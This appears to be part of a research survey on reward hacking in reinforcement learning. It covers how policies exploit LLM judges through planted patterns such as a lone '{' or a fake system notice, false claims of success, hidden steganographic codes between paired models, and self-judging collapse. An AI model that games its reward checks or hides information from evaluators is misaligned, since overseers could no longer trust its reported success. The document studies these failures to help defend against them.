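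Here N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step when training begins.

Suppose a policy generates 256 responses per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and that the judge accepts 20% of the time has an exposure of about 2.0 accepted responses per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of them and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of only about 0.7. By this measure, the policy should exploit the 20% error first, even though someone who audited the judge alone would worry about the 90% error.

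### A test with planted patterns

The policy in the experiment was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that solved maths problems. A direct judge compared its final answer with the correct one. Unlike a describer, such a judge is given both the goal and the correct answer, but it sometimes still accepts a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare assurance that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues measured how often seven judges accepted each of 14 such patterns.

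The untrained policy almost never produced the patterns. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 responses, an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepts every one. The researchers therefore added the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns, each at a dose of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. Across three versions of the policy, every pattern received every dose, which separates the effect of frequency from the effect of the judge's leniency. *Countdown-Code* (2026) had already found that about 1% of cheating examples in fine-tuning data can make the cheating return during reinforcement learning.

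Of the 36 main runs, 33 started from a seeded policy and three from an unseeded one. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers rose by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest frequency in two.

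Lyu and colleagues also compared the scores by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random exploited pattern scores higher than a random unexploited one. Exposure reached 0.974, the false-positive rate alone 0.937 and frequency alone 0.847. Exposure's lead over the false-positive rate looks small, probably because the judges reject most patterns nearly every time and either score is enough to rule those out. Identifying the exploited pattern among the few that remain is a harder test of the scores.

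A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. A judge fine-tuned to check answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the model it came from. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the original did on 13%.

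In the main runs, planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a policy would naturally start with. Six further runs used only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that the two patterns ranked differently by exposure than by one of its two factors, and recorded their predictions before training. The table shows the frequency, false-positive rate and resulting exposure for one of the two runs with each pair.

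| Exploited first | Other planted pattern |
|---|---|
| Claim of authority: 2.1%, 61%, exposure 3.3 | Assurance that a proof exists: 0.6%, 90%, exposure 1.4 |
| "{": 2.5%, 69%, exposure 4.3 | "Thought process:": 0.7%, 86%, exposure 1.5 |
| Assurance that a proof exists: 1.4%, 90%, exposure 3.2 | Fake system notice: 1.9%, 30%, exposure 1.4 |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. The patterns were planted in a single small model, so the result shows which loophole a policy exploits first when several are available, but not how often an ordinary policy would find one.

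Exposure also predicts when exploitation begins. In the main runs, which lasted 300 steps, it began after roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure. That gives about 140 steps for the pattern with an exposure of 2.0 and about 400, longer than the runs themselves, for the one with 0.7. In these runs, exploitation never began for any pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes runs in which a small language model received a hidden reward for using an arbitrary word in a story about a forest. The check always accepted the word, so only its frequency mattered. In these runs, rarity delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories at the start and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16%, or about one rewarded story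 every five steps, and reached 47.7% by step 100.

### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained policies on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and in no pair did it exploit a pattern only on the easy ones. The policy did not exploit some patterns on easy problems even when their exposures were as high as 9.4.

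Group relative policy optimisation explains much of the difference. The policy answers each problem eight times, and if the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

When the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. (The earlier figure of 2.65 comes from a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) When the judge accepts six, each accepted answer has an advantage of about 0.5. An exploit on a hard problem is often the only accepted answer in its group, while on an easy problem the judge also accepts several correct answers.

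Rejections matter too. A rejected answer has an advantage of about −0.35 in the group with one accepted answer and −1.6 in the group with six. An exploit that the judge accepts only some of the time therefore loses more on easy problems whenever it fails. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's other answers. Lyu and colleagues turn this into a second score:

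p × (FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

In the first ten steps, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. A pattern with a 50% false-positive rate would therefore raise the acceptance rate on the hard set and lower it on the easy set. The two sets came from different collections of problems, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

The second score gives a different prediction for the opening example. If the judge accepts 21% of all answers, a pattern that it accepts 20% of the time has a slightly negative average advantage, however common it is. The rare pattern with the 90% false-positive rate then ranks higher. The milder error ranks higher only if the judge accepts fewer than about 14% of answers overall. One run supports the second score. After a rule blocked the leading pattern, exposure predicted that a fake system notice would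 take its place. But the judge accepted the notice 30% of the time and the policy's answers in general 26% of the time, so the notice had only a small average advantage. It stayed flat, and another pattern won. Across the core runs, the second score had an AUROC of 0.993.

In Prime Intellect's experiments, the hidden word took over sooner when the visible task was either very hard or very easy. It reached half of the responses after 38 steps when the model had to pass every formatting check at once, 47 steps when only the easiest check counted, and 77 steps when the score averaged seven checks. Each setting appears to have had only one run, so the smaller differences may be noise. The apparent conflict with Lyu and colleagues probably comes from the reward. The word earned a bonus on top of the task score, so when every response passed the easy task, only the word could still raise one response's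 reward above another's. In the maths experiment, an exploit replaced the answer and could earn no more than a correct one.

Difficulty can also matter without training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more often at text games such as Wordle when the games were harder. The models' weights didn't change, so the advantage formula can't explain the increase.

### Later takeovers

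Exposure describes the starting policy, which training soon changes. Suppose the judge accepts pattern A 61% of the time and pattern B 90% of the time, but the policy produces A much more often at first. A therefore earns more total reward and becomes more common. Once A fills most groups, the average acceptance rate is close to 61%, and another copy of A gains almost nothing. B's rate is still nearly 30 points above the average, so B becomes more common whenever the policy produces it.

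Lyu and colleagues saw such takeovers in six runs, and the later pattern always had the higher false-positive rate. In three of the two-pattern runs, the later pattern appeared 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. In another run with the same two patterns as the example above, B disappeared from the policy's output before it could benefit, and A stayed.

The error that inflates a judge's scores most can therefore matter more in a long training run than its exposure suggests. Fixing just the first exploited error may delay exploitation only briefly. When the winning pattern was blocked in two runs, exploitation through another pattern began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

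### Errors that nobody planted

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), the policies received no planted patterns. Two small models solved school maths problems, and direct judges decided whether each solution was correct without seeing the right answer. With one of the judges, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Most of the wrong solutions that earned reward were fluent and ordinary. One got every earlier step right but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

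The judges didn't have the correct answer, which probably explains why these policies didn't turn to strings such as "{". A judge that has the answer rejects most wrong numbers, so the policy is left mainly with oddities like that to exploit. A judge without it also accepts common mistakes, which the policy already makes often. A describer that can't see whether the cup landed in the sink is closer to Wang's judges than to a judge that has the answer.

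Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, made a similar prediction for programming tasks with weak tests. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the weak tests, measured the share that failed a stronger set. This share predicted which tasks would give false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks flagged in advance, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

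But the false positives didn't become more common over 400 steps, and any drop in performance on new tasks was small. Some of them came from faults in the stronger tests, and Zhang confirmed that about half of the programs were wrong. The false positives probably didn't increase because correct programs earned the same reward and the wrong ones had too little in common for training to reinforce a single habit. On the task that kept producing the most false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

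*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) supports that reading. It recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. In one setup, the model could see some of the tests. At the start, ordinary wrong programs that passed only those tests were fairly common. Programs with the expected outputs written in were much rarer, yet these came to dominate. Writing in the outputs is one habit that works on many problems, so rewarding it on one problem can make it more likely on others, whereas an ordinary mistake tends to be specific to one problem. Exposure does not capture this difference because it counts both kinds of error the same way.

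The starting rate of cheating also did not determine when cheating took over. It took over earlier with more attempts per problem, and also when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that the order matters because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with the cheating.

A feature that accompanies good answers can also become more common as the policy improves at its task, before a bonus for that feature has much effect. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a bonus for features such as certain words or praise of its own answer. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It began late for self-praise, which early in training was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and much sooner for features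 that were about equally common in both. Two of the eight combinations of feature and task never led to exploitation. The researchers suspect the features were too rare, but they didn't test this.

### Refusals and evidence from images

A common habit can also increase a policy's reward because of how the reward weighs different mistakes. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Fixed rules computed the reward, so there was no describer, but one version of the reward checked what the policy wrote about the image.

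The simplest reward gave +1.5 for answering a harmless question and −1.5 for refusing it. For a risky question, it gave +3 for refusing and −3 for answering. The training set had 415 harmless and 234 risky questions. Although most questions were harmless, refusing everything earned an average of +0.12, while answering everything earned −0.12. A larger model checking the outputs classified 42.6% of the smallest policy's responses as reward hacking. When the researchers added ambiguous questions, on which refusing earned more than answering, the figure rose to 48.1%.

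Adding a reward for words shared with a reference answer lowered the rate. So did larger models:

| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer or refuse | 42.6% | 18.3% |
| Plus words from a reference answer | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| Plus words for visible objects | 27.7% | 14.1% |

A larger model alone did not fix the simplest reward. At 32 billion parameters, the checking model still scored 54.9% of the trained policy's responses below the starting model's.

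The training algorithm also affected how often models hacked the reward. In a stress test, one exact refusal phrase earned +5 and most other responses earned −1. Hacking rates were 48% to 53% with group relative policy optimisation and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group. If one response in eight earns +5 and the rest earn −1, RLOO gives the +5 response an advantage of 6. Group relative policy optimisation gives it about 2.6 because it divides by the spread of the rewards, so a reward above +5 would not increase the advantage. DAPO hacked about as often as RLOO with the smallest model (67.2%) but had the lowest rate of the three algorithms with the eight-billion-parameter model (45.5%).

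Yao and colleagues also propose a "newly rewarded failure rate", which is the share of hacking among cases in which the trained policy earns more reward than the starting model. In several settings this share was higher than the overall hacking rate, and they conclude that training creates new failures. The measure doesn't quite establish that, because it doesn't exclude cases in which the starting model's response was also hacking. For example, two refusals of the same harmless question can differ in reward merely because one is shorter. The lower scores after training are better evidence of real harm.

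The setup in the last row of the table is the most similar to a goal describer. The reward checked the response against a list of things visible in the image, so a policy could earn credit by naming them without using them to answer the question. Yao and colleagues show a response that gives the right answer about a chart but invents the visual evidence for it. Adding the check raised the hacking rate at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. On 320 test questions, that is 7 to 11 responses per size, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single difference.

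On chart questions, a vision-language model checked the evidence instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the contrast to the more reliable check, but the task changed too. The same model checked the evidence in training and later identified the hacking, which could bias the comparison in this version's favour.

### From judges to describers

None of these experiments trained a policy against a describer that reads a trajectory and a matcher that compares the description with the commanded goal, so the claims below are inferences from them.

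For a describer, the false-positive rate in the exposure formula is the chance that the matcher accepts the description of a given kind of failed attempt. Suppose a robot drops the cup beside the sink in 10% of its attempts, and the describer reports "in the sink" for 15% of those. With 256 attempts per step, these drops have an exposure of 3.8. A strange arm movement that the describer always reports as a success, but that the robot makes only once in 10,000 attempts, has an exposure of 0.03. The policy should learn to exploit the drops beside the sink first, provided that the describer and matcher accept fewer than 15% of attempts overall.

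A policy is therefore more likely to start by exploiting generous labels for behaviour it already shows than by finding a rare trick. The earlier cabinet run fits this, since the policy already opened the wrong drawer fairly often before training. For language-model agents, a false written claim of success is an obvious candidate for the first exploit, since agents already make such claims without anyone planting them. A long run can still reach a very unlikely trick, as it did when the NetHack agent learned to hallucinate the Oracle.

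Each commanded goal needs its own estimate. The matcher may accept the description "the robot moved the cup" when the instruction is to move the cup, but reject it when the instruction is to put the cup in the sink. A habit could look harmless on average but have high exposure on one common instruction.

To test this directly, researchers would first collect several thousand attempts by an untrained policy on tasks where a hidden check measures the outcome. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 samples, about 5% of the responses in one training run, to find every pattern that could win. The researchers would use the recorded states to sort the failures into habits, run the describer and matcher on each, and publish a prediction of which habit will win before training begins. They would then train several copies of the policy against the frozen describer, on both hard and easy tasks, and use the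 hidden check to track every habit.

Two experiments would test whether the product of a habit's starting frequency and its false-positive rate predicts which habit spreads first. The first keeps the starting policy but uses a describer that is generous with different labels, which changes the false-positive rates. The second keeps the describer but fine-tunes the policy slightly on one habit, which changes that habit's frequency. If the first habit to spread doesn't change as predicted in either experiment, the account doesn't carry over to describers. The test should also include a rare trick that the describer always accepts, and run long enough to see whether that trick takes over later.

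## Describers trained together with the policy

In most runs described so far, the judge stayed fixed while the policy changed. The matching critic for navigation, for example, learned from routes with human-written instructions and was then frozen. A describer with its own weights can also learn during the same run as the policy. It learns to recover the commanded goal from the trajectory, while the policy learns to produce trajectories that make this easy.

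Information theory gives the usual objective for such a pair. Let G be the commanded goal, T the trajectory, and p(G | T) the true probability of the goal given the trajectory, which depends on how the policy behaves. The information that the trajectory carries about the goal is

I(G; T) = H(G) − H(G | T) = H(G) + E[log p(G | T)]

Nobody can compute p(G | T) for a complicated policy, so the describer's estimate q(G | T) takes its place. The difference between the average of log p and the average of log q is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is never negative. Therefore

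I(G; T) ≥ H(G) + E[log q(G | T)]

The first term, H(G), is the uncertainty about the goal before seeing the trajectory. As *VendiRL* (2025) explains, it is largest when all goals are equally likely. For four such goals it is ln 4, or about 1.39. The second term is the average log-probability that the describer gives to the commanded goal. It is 0 if the describer is always certain and right, and −ln 4 if it gives all four goals equal probability. The total therefore runs from 0 to ln 4. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) treats this total as the logarithm of an effective number of goals that the describer can tell apart. A describer that always gives the commanded goal a probability of 0.7 reaches 1.39 − 0.36 = 1.03, which corresponds to about 2.8 goals.

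Training the describer raises the bound by bringing q closer to p, and training the policy raises it by making the policy's trajectories easier to tell apart. Neither step involves checking whether a trajectory achieved the goal.

### Twenty-four equally good pairings

Suppose the four commands are to put a cup in the sink, on the rack, on the shelf or in the drawer, and the policy can reliably deliver the cup to each place. If each command sends the cup to a different place, and the describer learns which command goes with which place, the objective reaches its maximum of ln 4. All 24 ways of pairing commands with places reach this score. In some of them, the policy puts the cup on the rack when given the command "sink", and the describer labels that outcome "sink".

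| Goals really achieved | All pairings | Pairings left once labelled data fixes "sink" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 |

Only one of the 24 pairings is the intended one, and in nine others the robot never does what the command says. A pairing picked at random achieves one of the four goals on average, or two if labelled recordings have taught both models what "sink" means. The behaviours don't have to be deliveries, since four different arm gestures that leave the cup untouched would also reach ln 4.

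More training can't solve this, because the objective is symmetric. Swapping two commands in both the policy's input and the describer's output leaves the maximum score unchanged. Information from outside the policy and describer has to break the tie, and some is usually available. Real instructions share words, so labels for one command also constrain others. A describer that starts from a pretrained model already uses words in roughly the usual way, and training may never move it far from there. The figure of 24 counts the pairings the objective allows, but doesn't measure how often a real system drifts to a wrong one.

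### Skills that only need to differ

In one area of research, the lack of fixed meanings is harmless. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, used the bound to teach simulated robots a repertoire of skills without any task reward. At the start of each episode, their algorithm draws a number z, which stands for a skill. A discriminator, which plays the describer's part, estimates z from each state s that the agent visits, and the agent earns

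log q(z | s) − log p(z)

plus a bonus for acting as randomly as possible. A simulated cheetah learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips. The skill numbers mean nothing beforehand, so any pairing of numbers with behaviours is acceptable.

Eysenbach and colleagues call the training a "cooperative game" and credit the cooperation with making it stable. But this cooperation is a weakness when the describer is supposed to supervise the policy, because each model adjusts to whatever the other does. Their appendix gives a small example of the pairing problem. With two skills on a square grid, the objective without the randomness bonus is at its maximum whether one skill stays in the top half and the other in the bottom, or one stays in the left half and the other in the right.

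The differences can also be trivial. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that slightly different states are enough to tell two skills apart. The bonus for random actions counteracts this, because noisy movements make slightly different skills overlap, but it can't make the differences useful. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned skills for walking along many kinds of curve, but none for walking in a straight line. It did better on a navigation task when the researchers gave the discriminator only the position of the ant's centre of mass, which they had chosen by hand as the relevant feature.

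H(G) matters when the algorithm also chooses the goals. An earlier method in their comparison learned how often to draw each skill, and it soon drew only a handful. It drew skills that were already easy to tell apart more often, so those skills received more training. This problem doesn't arise when users choose the goals, but a system that sets its own practice goals could come to favor the ones it already signals well.

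### Hidden codes and private conventions

A trained describer may use differences that people cannot see. The image-translation system CycleGAN trains a network F to turn aerial photographs into maps and a network G to turn maps back into photographs. Training penalises the difference between a photograph x and its reconstruction G(F(x)), much as a describe-then-compare reward penalises a mismatch between a goal and its reconstruction. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the generated map, yet the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places.

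F had stored the details in a faint, fine-grained pattern on the map. Noise with a typical size of three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise had little effect, which suggests that G took most of its information from the fine pattern and little from the visible map.

F and G learned to use the code together. Chu and colleagues measured how much they had to alter a map to make G produce a photograph of their choice, and the change needed shrank during training. They trace the problem to photographs containing more information than maps. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, but training penalizes any difference from the original photograph, so the map has to carry the extra details.

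"Put the cup in the sink" and "could you place the cup in the sink" call for the same behaviour. If the reward depends on the describer recovering the exact wording, the policy can get more reward by encoding the wording in irrelevant movements, and a describer trained together with the policy can learn to decode those movements.

Private conventions can form even when every message is in plain, correct English. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) describes an experiment in which a speaker described an image and a listener had to pick it out. The speaker chose from captions that belonged to the right image, so its messages were fluent and accurate. In one version, the listener trained with the speaker succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 88% for a human listener. The gap widened as the researchers let training change more of the two models. In one example, the caption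 "Mike has a hat" was equally true of both images the listener had to choose between, so a human could only guess. The trained listener could still pick the right one, presumably because the two models had learned to associate that caption with one kind of image.

The paper calls this pragmatic drift. An auditor who only checks whether each message is true would miss it. A better test is to use a listener from outside the pair. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021), speakers with a large vocabulary did well with the listener they had trained with, even in new games, but not with a listener that had trained separately. The equivalent test here is to have a describer that took no part in the training describe the policy's trajectories. If its descriptions match the commanded goals much less often than the original describer's do, the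 original pair has probably developed a code of its own.

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) concludes from earlier work that training the speaker and listener together is likely to make meanings drift, and that keeping the listener fixed largely prevents this. The speaker can still exploit the fixed listener's statistical quirks. Freezing a describer therefore stops it from learning the policy's private code, but the policy can still find errors the describer already makes.

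### Labels from outside the pair

The describer in the bound learns from the commanded goal, whatever the policy did. If the command was "sink" and the cup landed on the rack, the update teaches the describer to label that result "sink". A second model that learns from other labels may not learn to do this.

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues built such a system, called AGILE. The agent moves coloured blocks around a five-by-five grid, following instructions such as to put a red circle directly north of a blue square. The reward model is a direct judge, since it receives both the instruction and an image of the grid. It has its own weights and learns to distinguish positive examples from an expert, which pair an instruction with a grid that fulfils it, from negative examples, which pair an instruction with a grid the policy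 produced while following it. The agent earns a reward at each step if the model's output D is above 0.5. If the policy earns reward for a grid that doesn't fulfil the instruction, that grid can become a negative example, and the model can learn to stop rewarding it.

The trouble is that the policy's successes become negatives too. An ideal classifier trained in this way would output

D = e / (e + b)

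where e is how often a grid occurs among the expert examples and b is how often it occurs among the policy's. Suppose the policy always fulfils an instruction in the same corner, and the resulting grid makes up 2% of its examples but 1% of the experts'. D is then 0.33, and a real success earns nothing.

Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the policy's grids by D, discard the highest-scoring ones as probable successes and use only the rest as negatives. Keeping just the lowest-scoring 25% worked best. Discarding so many can make sense because a good policy reaches the goal early and can stay there, so successes may make up most of its grids. When they kept more, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps.

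This rule also discards failures that the reward model scores highly, which are the ones a policy would exploit. In the grid world, between 20% and 50% of the rewards were false positives during the first 20 million steps, but the reward model's accuracy later peaked at 99.5%. The agent also reached 99.5% success, against 99.9% for the best agent trained on the true reward. Bahdanau and colleagues think the early false positives even helped, by giving the agent an easier task to start with.

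The agent relied heavily on the expert examples. The best results required more than 100,000 of them, and with 8,000 the agent reached about 60%. The 990 instructions came from a small grammar and shared a vocabulary, so the examples also determined the meaning of instructions that had no examples of their own. When the researchers held back a tenth of the instructions, the agent did as well on those as on the others.

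Results were less reassuring on a second task, in which the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes and there was no program to check the result. Bahdanau and colleagues trained ten pairs of policy and reward model and kept the pair whose policy earned the most modelled reward, a measure that doesn't distinguish success from exploitation. People then judged 200 final grids and found the right shape in 92% of episodes with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight. The researchers say the extra blocks got in the agent's way. They don't report how often the reward model classified the failures as successes, so exploitation could also have played a part.

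*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2021) uses an actual describer. Its agent walks through reconstructed buildings, as in the matching-critic study. A goal generator first learns to write an instruction for a given walk, using example routes that people have annotated, and then stays fixed. The reward function trains on each of the policy's walks twice, as a positive example when paired with the generated instruction and as a negative example when paired with the commanded one. Half of the positive examples still come from the annotated routes.

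This gives the reward function correct examples of new behaviour without new human labels, as long as the generator labels the behaviour correctly. If it writes "stop in the laundry room" for a walk that ends in the hallway outside, the reward function learns to reward stopping short. Zhou and Small measured success by the agent's final position, and their method beat several others by a wide margin, so such errors can't have ruined the training.

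### Updating or freezing

The argument for updating a describer is that training leads the policy to behave in ways the describer has never seen. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends updating the evaluator for this reason, but warns that the policy and evaluator may settle into a new, better-hidden form of reward hacking.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of a frozen judge failing. Two small language models solved maths problems, and the judge, a reward model, compared each solution with the correct answer. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of problems.

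| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model, frozen | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Reward model, updated | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the frozen model, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, while its accuracy on one set of problems fell from 58% to below 52%. With the updated model, the reward stayed around 0.5.

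Each update trained the reward model to score a correct solution above a wrong one. The current policy wrote the correct solution, which the rule-based checker had accepted, and a language model deliberately corrupted it to produce the wrong one. The checker misses 37% of correct solutions, but 96% of the solutions it accepts are correct, so the labels were reliable. The reward model became harder to exploit, but its accuracy on a standard benchmark hardly changed during training, so the benchmark didn't measure whatever caused the improvement.

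The result is strong evidence against that frozen model but weaker evidence for updating a describer. The checker alone did almost as well as the updated model, and people use describers mainly where no such checker exists.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested collecting fresh labels in every round. In each of four rounds, a large reward model standing in for human judges compared pairs of the current policy's answers. A much smaller reward model learned from these comparisons, and the policy then trained against the smaller model. Exploitation of the small model shrank from round to round but never fully disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training the small model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Starting each round from the original policy was also safer, because policies carried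 over from an earlier round often failed to recover from the exploitation they had learned.

An update without reliable labels has the symmetry of the pairing example. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), an evaluator reads several answers to the same prompt and writes yes-or-no criteria, which a frozen model then applies. The evaluator earns reward for criteria that separate the answers:

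v (1 − v)

where v is the share of answers that receive a "yes". The paper points out that turning every yes into a no leaves this reward unchanged but reverses the ranking. It therefore adds a second reward for agreeing with answers whose ranking is already known.

The ranked answers mattered less than one would expect from this argument. The evaluator's average accuracy was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranked answers and 52.7% without the reward for separating answers. The evaluator began as an ordinary language model, which already writes criteria where "yes" means something good, and this is probably why the ranking didn't flip. The evaluator might drift further in a longer run.

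The same paper also found that, after one round of policy training, an evaluator updated on the new policy's answers improved that policy more than the old evaluator did on all four writing benchmarks. Other language models scored those benchmarks, so the gains could partly reflect scoring biases that such models share. But the trained policies also improved on maths and coding tasks with checkable answers.

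The best case for freezing comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a model to predict whether a maths solution was correct, using about 560,000 solutions with known outcomes. They then froze the model and used it as the only reward. After 300 steps, the policy averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained on true outcomes. Both started from 40.0%, so there was little to gain in either case. The stronger evidence is that the frozen model ranked the policy's solutions as well after 310 steps as at the start.

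That stability depended on how the researchers used the score. The frozen model gave longer solutions lower scores even when they were equally correct, and a policy trained on the raw score shortened its solutions by 73% within 100 steps. Li and colleagues therefore corrected the score for length and set the reward to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, so raising the score further above the threshold did not increase the reward. One policy trained with the correction but no threshold did better for a while than the one trained on true outcomes, then lost the gain as the length of its solutions drifted.

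The frozen model also failed on unfamiliar input. When a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off nearly all solutions, only 21% of the solutions the model rewarded were correct. A policy trained under that limit solved more problems within 1,024 tokens, but its accuracy with room for full solutions fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

The two frozen reward models gave opposite results, and several differences could explain why. Hong and colleagues rewarded the policy with a continuous score, and their reward model had learned from the solutions of eleven other language models. The reward model that held up had learned from earlier versions of the same policy. That policy had already trained for 700 steps, so it probably had less left to change. Hong and colleagues tried a threshold only with the updated model, where it made little difference. Running their frozen model with a threshold would show how much of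 the collapse came from the continuous score.

The labels used to train a describer probably matter more than whether its weights change. Training it on human descriptions of the policy's latest trajectories would keep it accurate on new behavior without teaching it the policy's code. If the commanded goal were used as the label instead, training would raise agreement between the describer's output and the command even if the cup kept landing on the rack.

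## One set of weights that both acts and judges

A developer can save the cost of a second model by using one language model with two prompts, one to carry out the task and another to judge or describe the attempt. Every update to the policy then also changes the judge.

Write θ for the shared weights, π_θ for the policy and r_θ(τ, g) for the reward that the same model, in its judging role, gives trajectory τ under goal g. Training tries to raise the average of r_θ(τ, g) over the policy's own attempts. By the product rule, the gradient of that average has two terms:

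E[r_θ(τ, g) ∇ log π_θ(τ | g)] + E[∇ r_θ(τ, g)]

The first term makes highly scored trajectories more probable, and the second raises the scores of trajectories the policy already produces. The second term is zero when the judge is frozen and has its own weights.

Ordinary policy-gradient training follows only the first term, because it treats each reward as a fixed number and doesn't differentiate through the judge. The second term enters directly if the algorithm also uses the same reward to train the judge's written verdicts, because training then rewards the model for writing "yes".

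It can also enter as a side effect. A small step of size η along the first term changes the score of any fixed trajectory τ′ by about

η ∇r_θ(τ′, g) · E[A ∇ log π_θ(τ | g)]

where A is the advantage. With separate weights this product is zero. With shared weights it can be positive, which makes the judge more lenient, or negative, which makes it stricter. The formula doesn't favour either direction, but leniency seems the likelier one, since a model that has just learned to produce a certain kind of answer may also come to find it more acceptable.

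*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) shows how far such side effects can spread when models train on their own assessments of their answers, without labels. The self-assessed reward can keep rising while accuracy falls, until the model gives the same answer to every problem. The paper traces this collapse to a direction in the weights that all the problems share. Removing that direction prevented the collapse, and adding it back caused it. The spillover here is between problems, so spillover from acting to judging would need a separate test.

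Researchers can separate the two routes after a run by pairing old and new versions of the policy and the judge. If the trained judge passes more of the starting policy's failures than the starting judge did, the judge has become more lenient. If the starting judge passes more of the trained policy's failures than of the starting policy's, the policy has learned to exploit errors the judge had from the beginning.

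### Checklists and always-yes collapse

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to follow instructions that contain several requirements. Another model first turned each instruction into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions. The reward came from a direct judge, which read the instruction, the answer and one question at a time. In the basic version, the reward was the share of questions the judge answered "yes". If the instruction asks for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", an answer that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3.

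A checklist makes the reward less noisy. If the judge's errors on K questions are independent, the variance of their average is at most 1/(4K), or about 0.03 for eight questions, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict. But a longer checklist doesn't correct for leniency. If a judge approves 90% of unmet requirements, an answer that meets none of them still gets an average reward of 0.9.

A program could check every requirement in the training instructions, so the researchers could measure true success without using it as the reward. With a separate, frozen judge of 20 billion parameters, accuracy on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval rose from 73.9% to 84.2% after 500 steps, and with a 120-billion-parameter judge it rose to 85.0%. Training on the program's checks instead gave 88.9%. The smaller judge produced a large gain even though it approved about 28% of unmet requirements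 in a test on the starting policy's answers.

When the policy judged itself without safeguards, accuracy instead fell to 55.1% by step 400 while the measured reward improved. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse", in which the judge comes to approve nearly every answer on nearly every question. They give two causes. The first is shared errors, meaning that a model may be most overconfident when judging the answers it most readily produces. The second is gradient coupling, described above as the second route.

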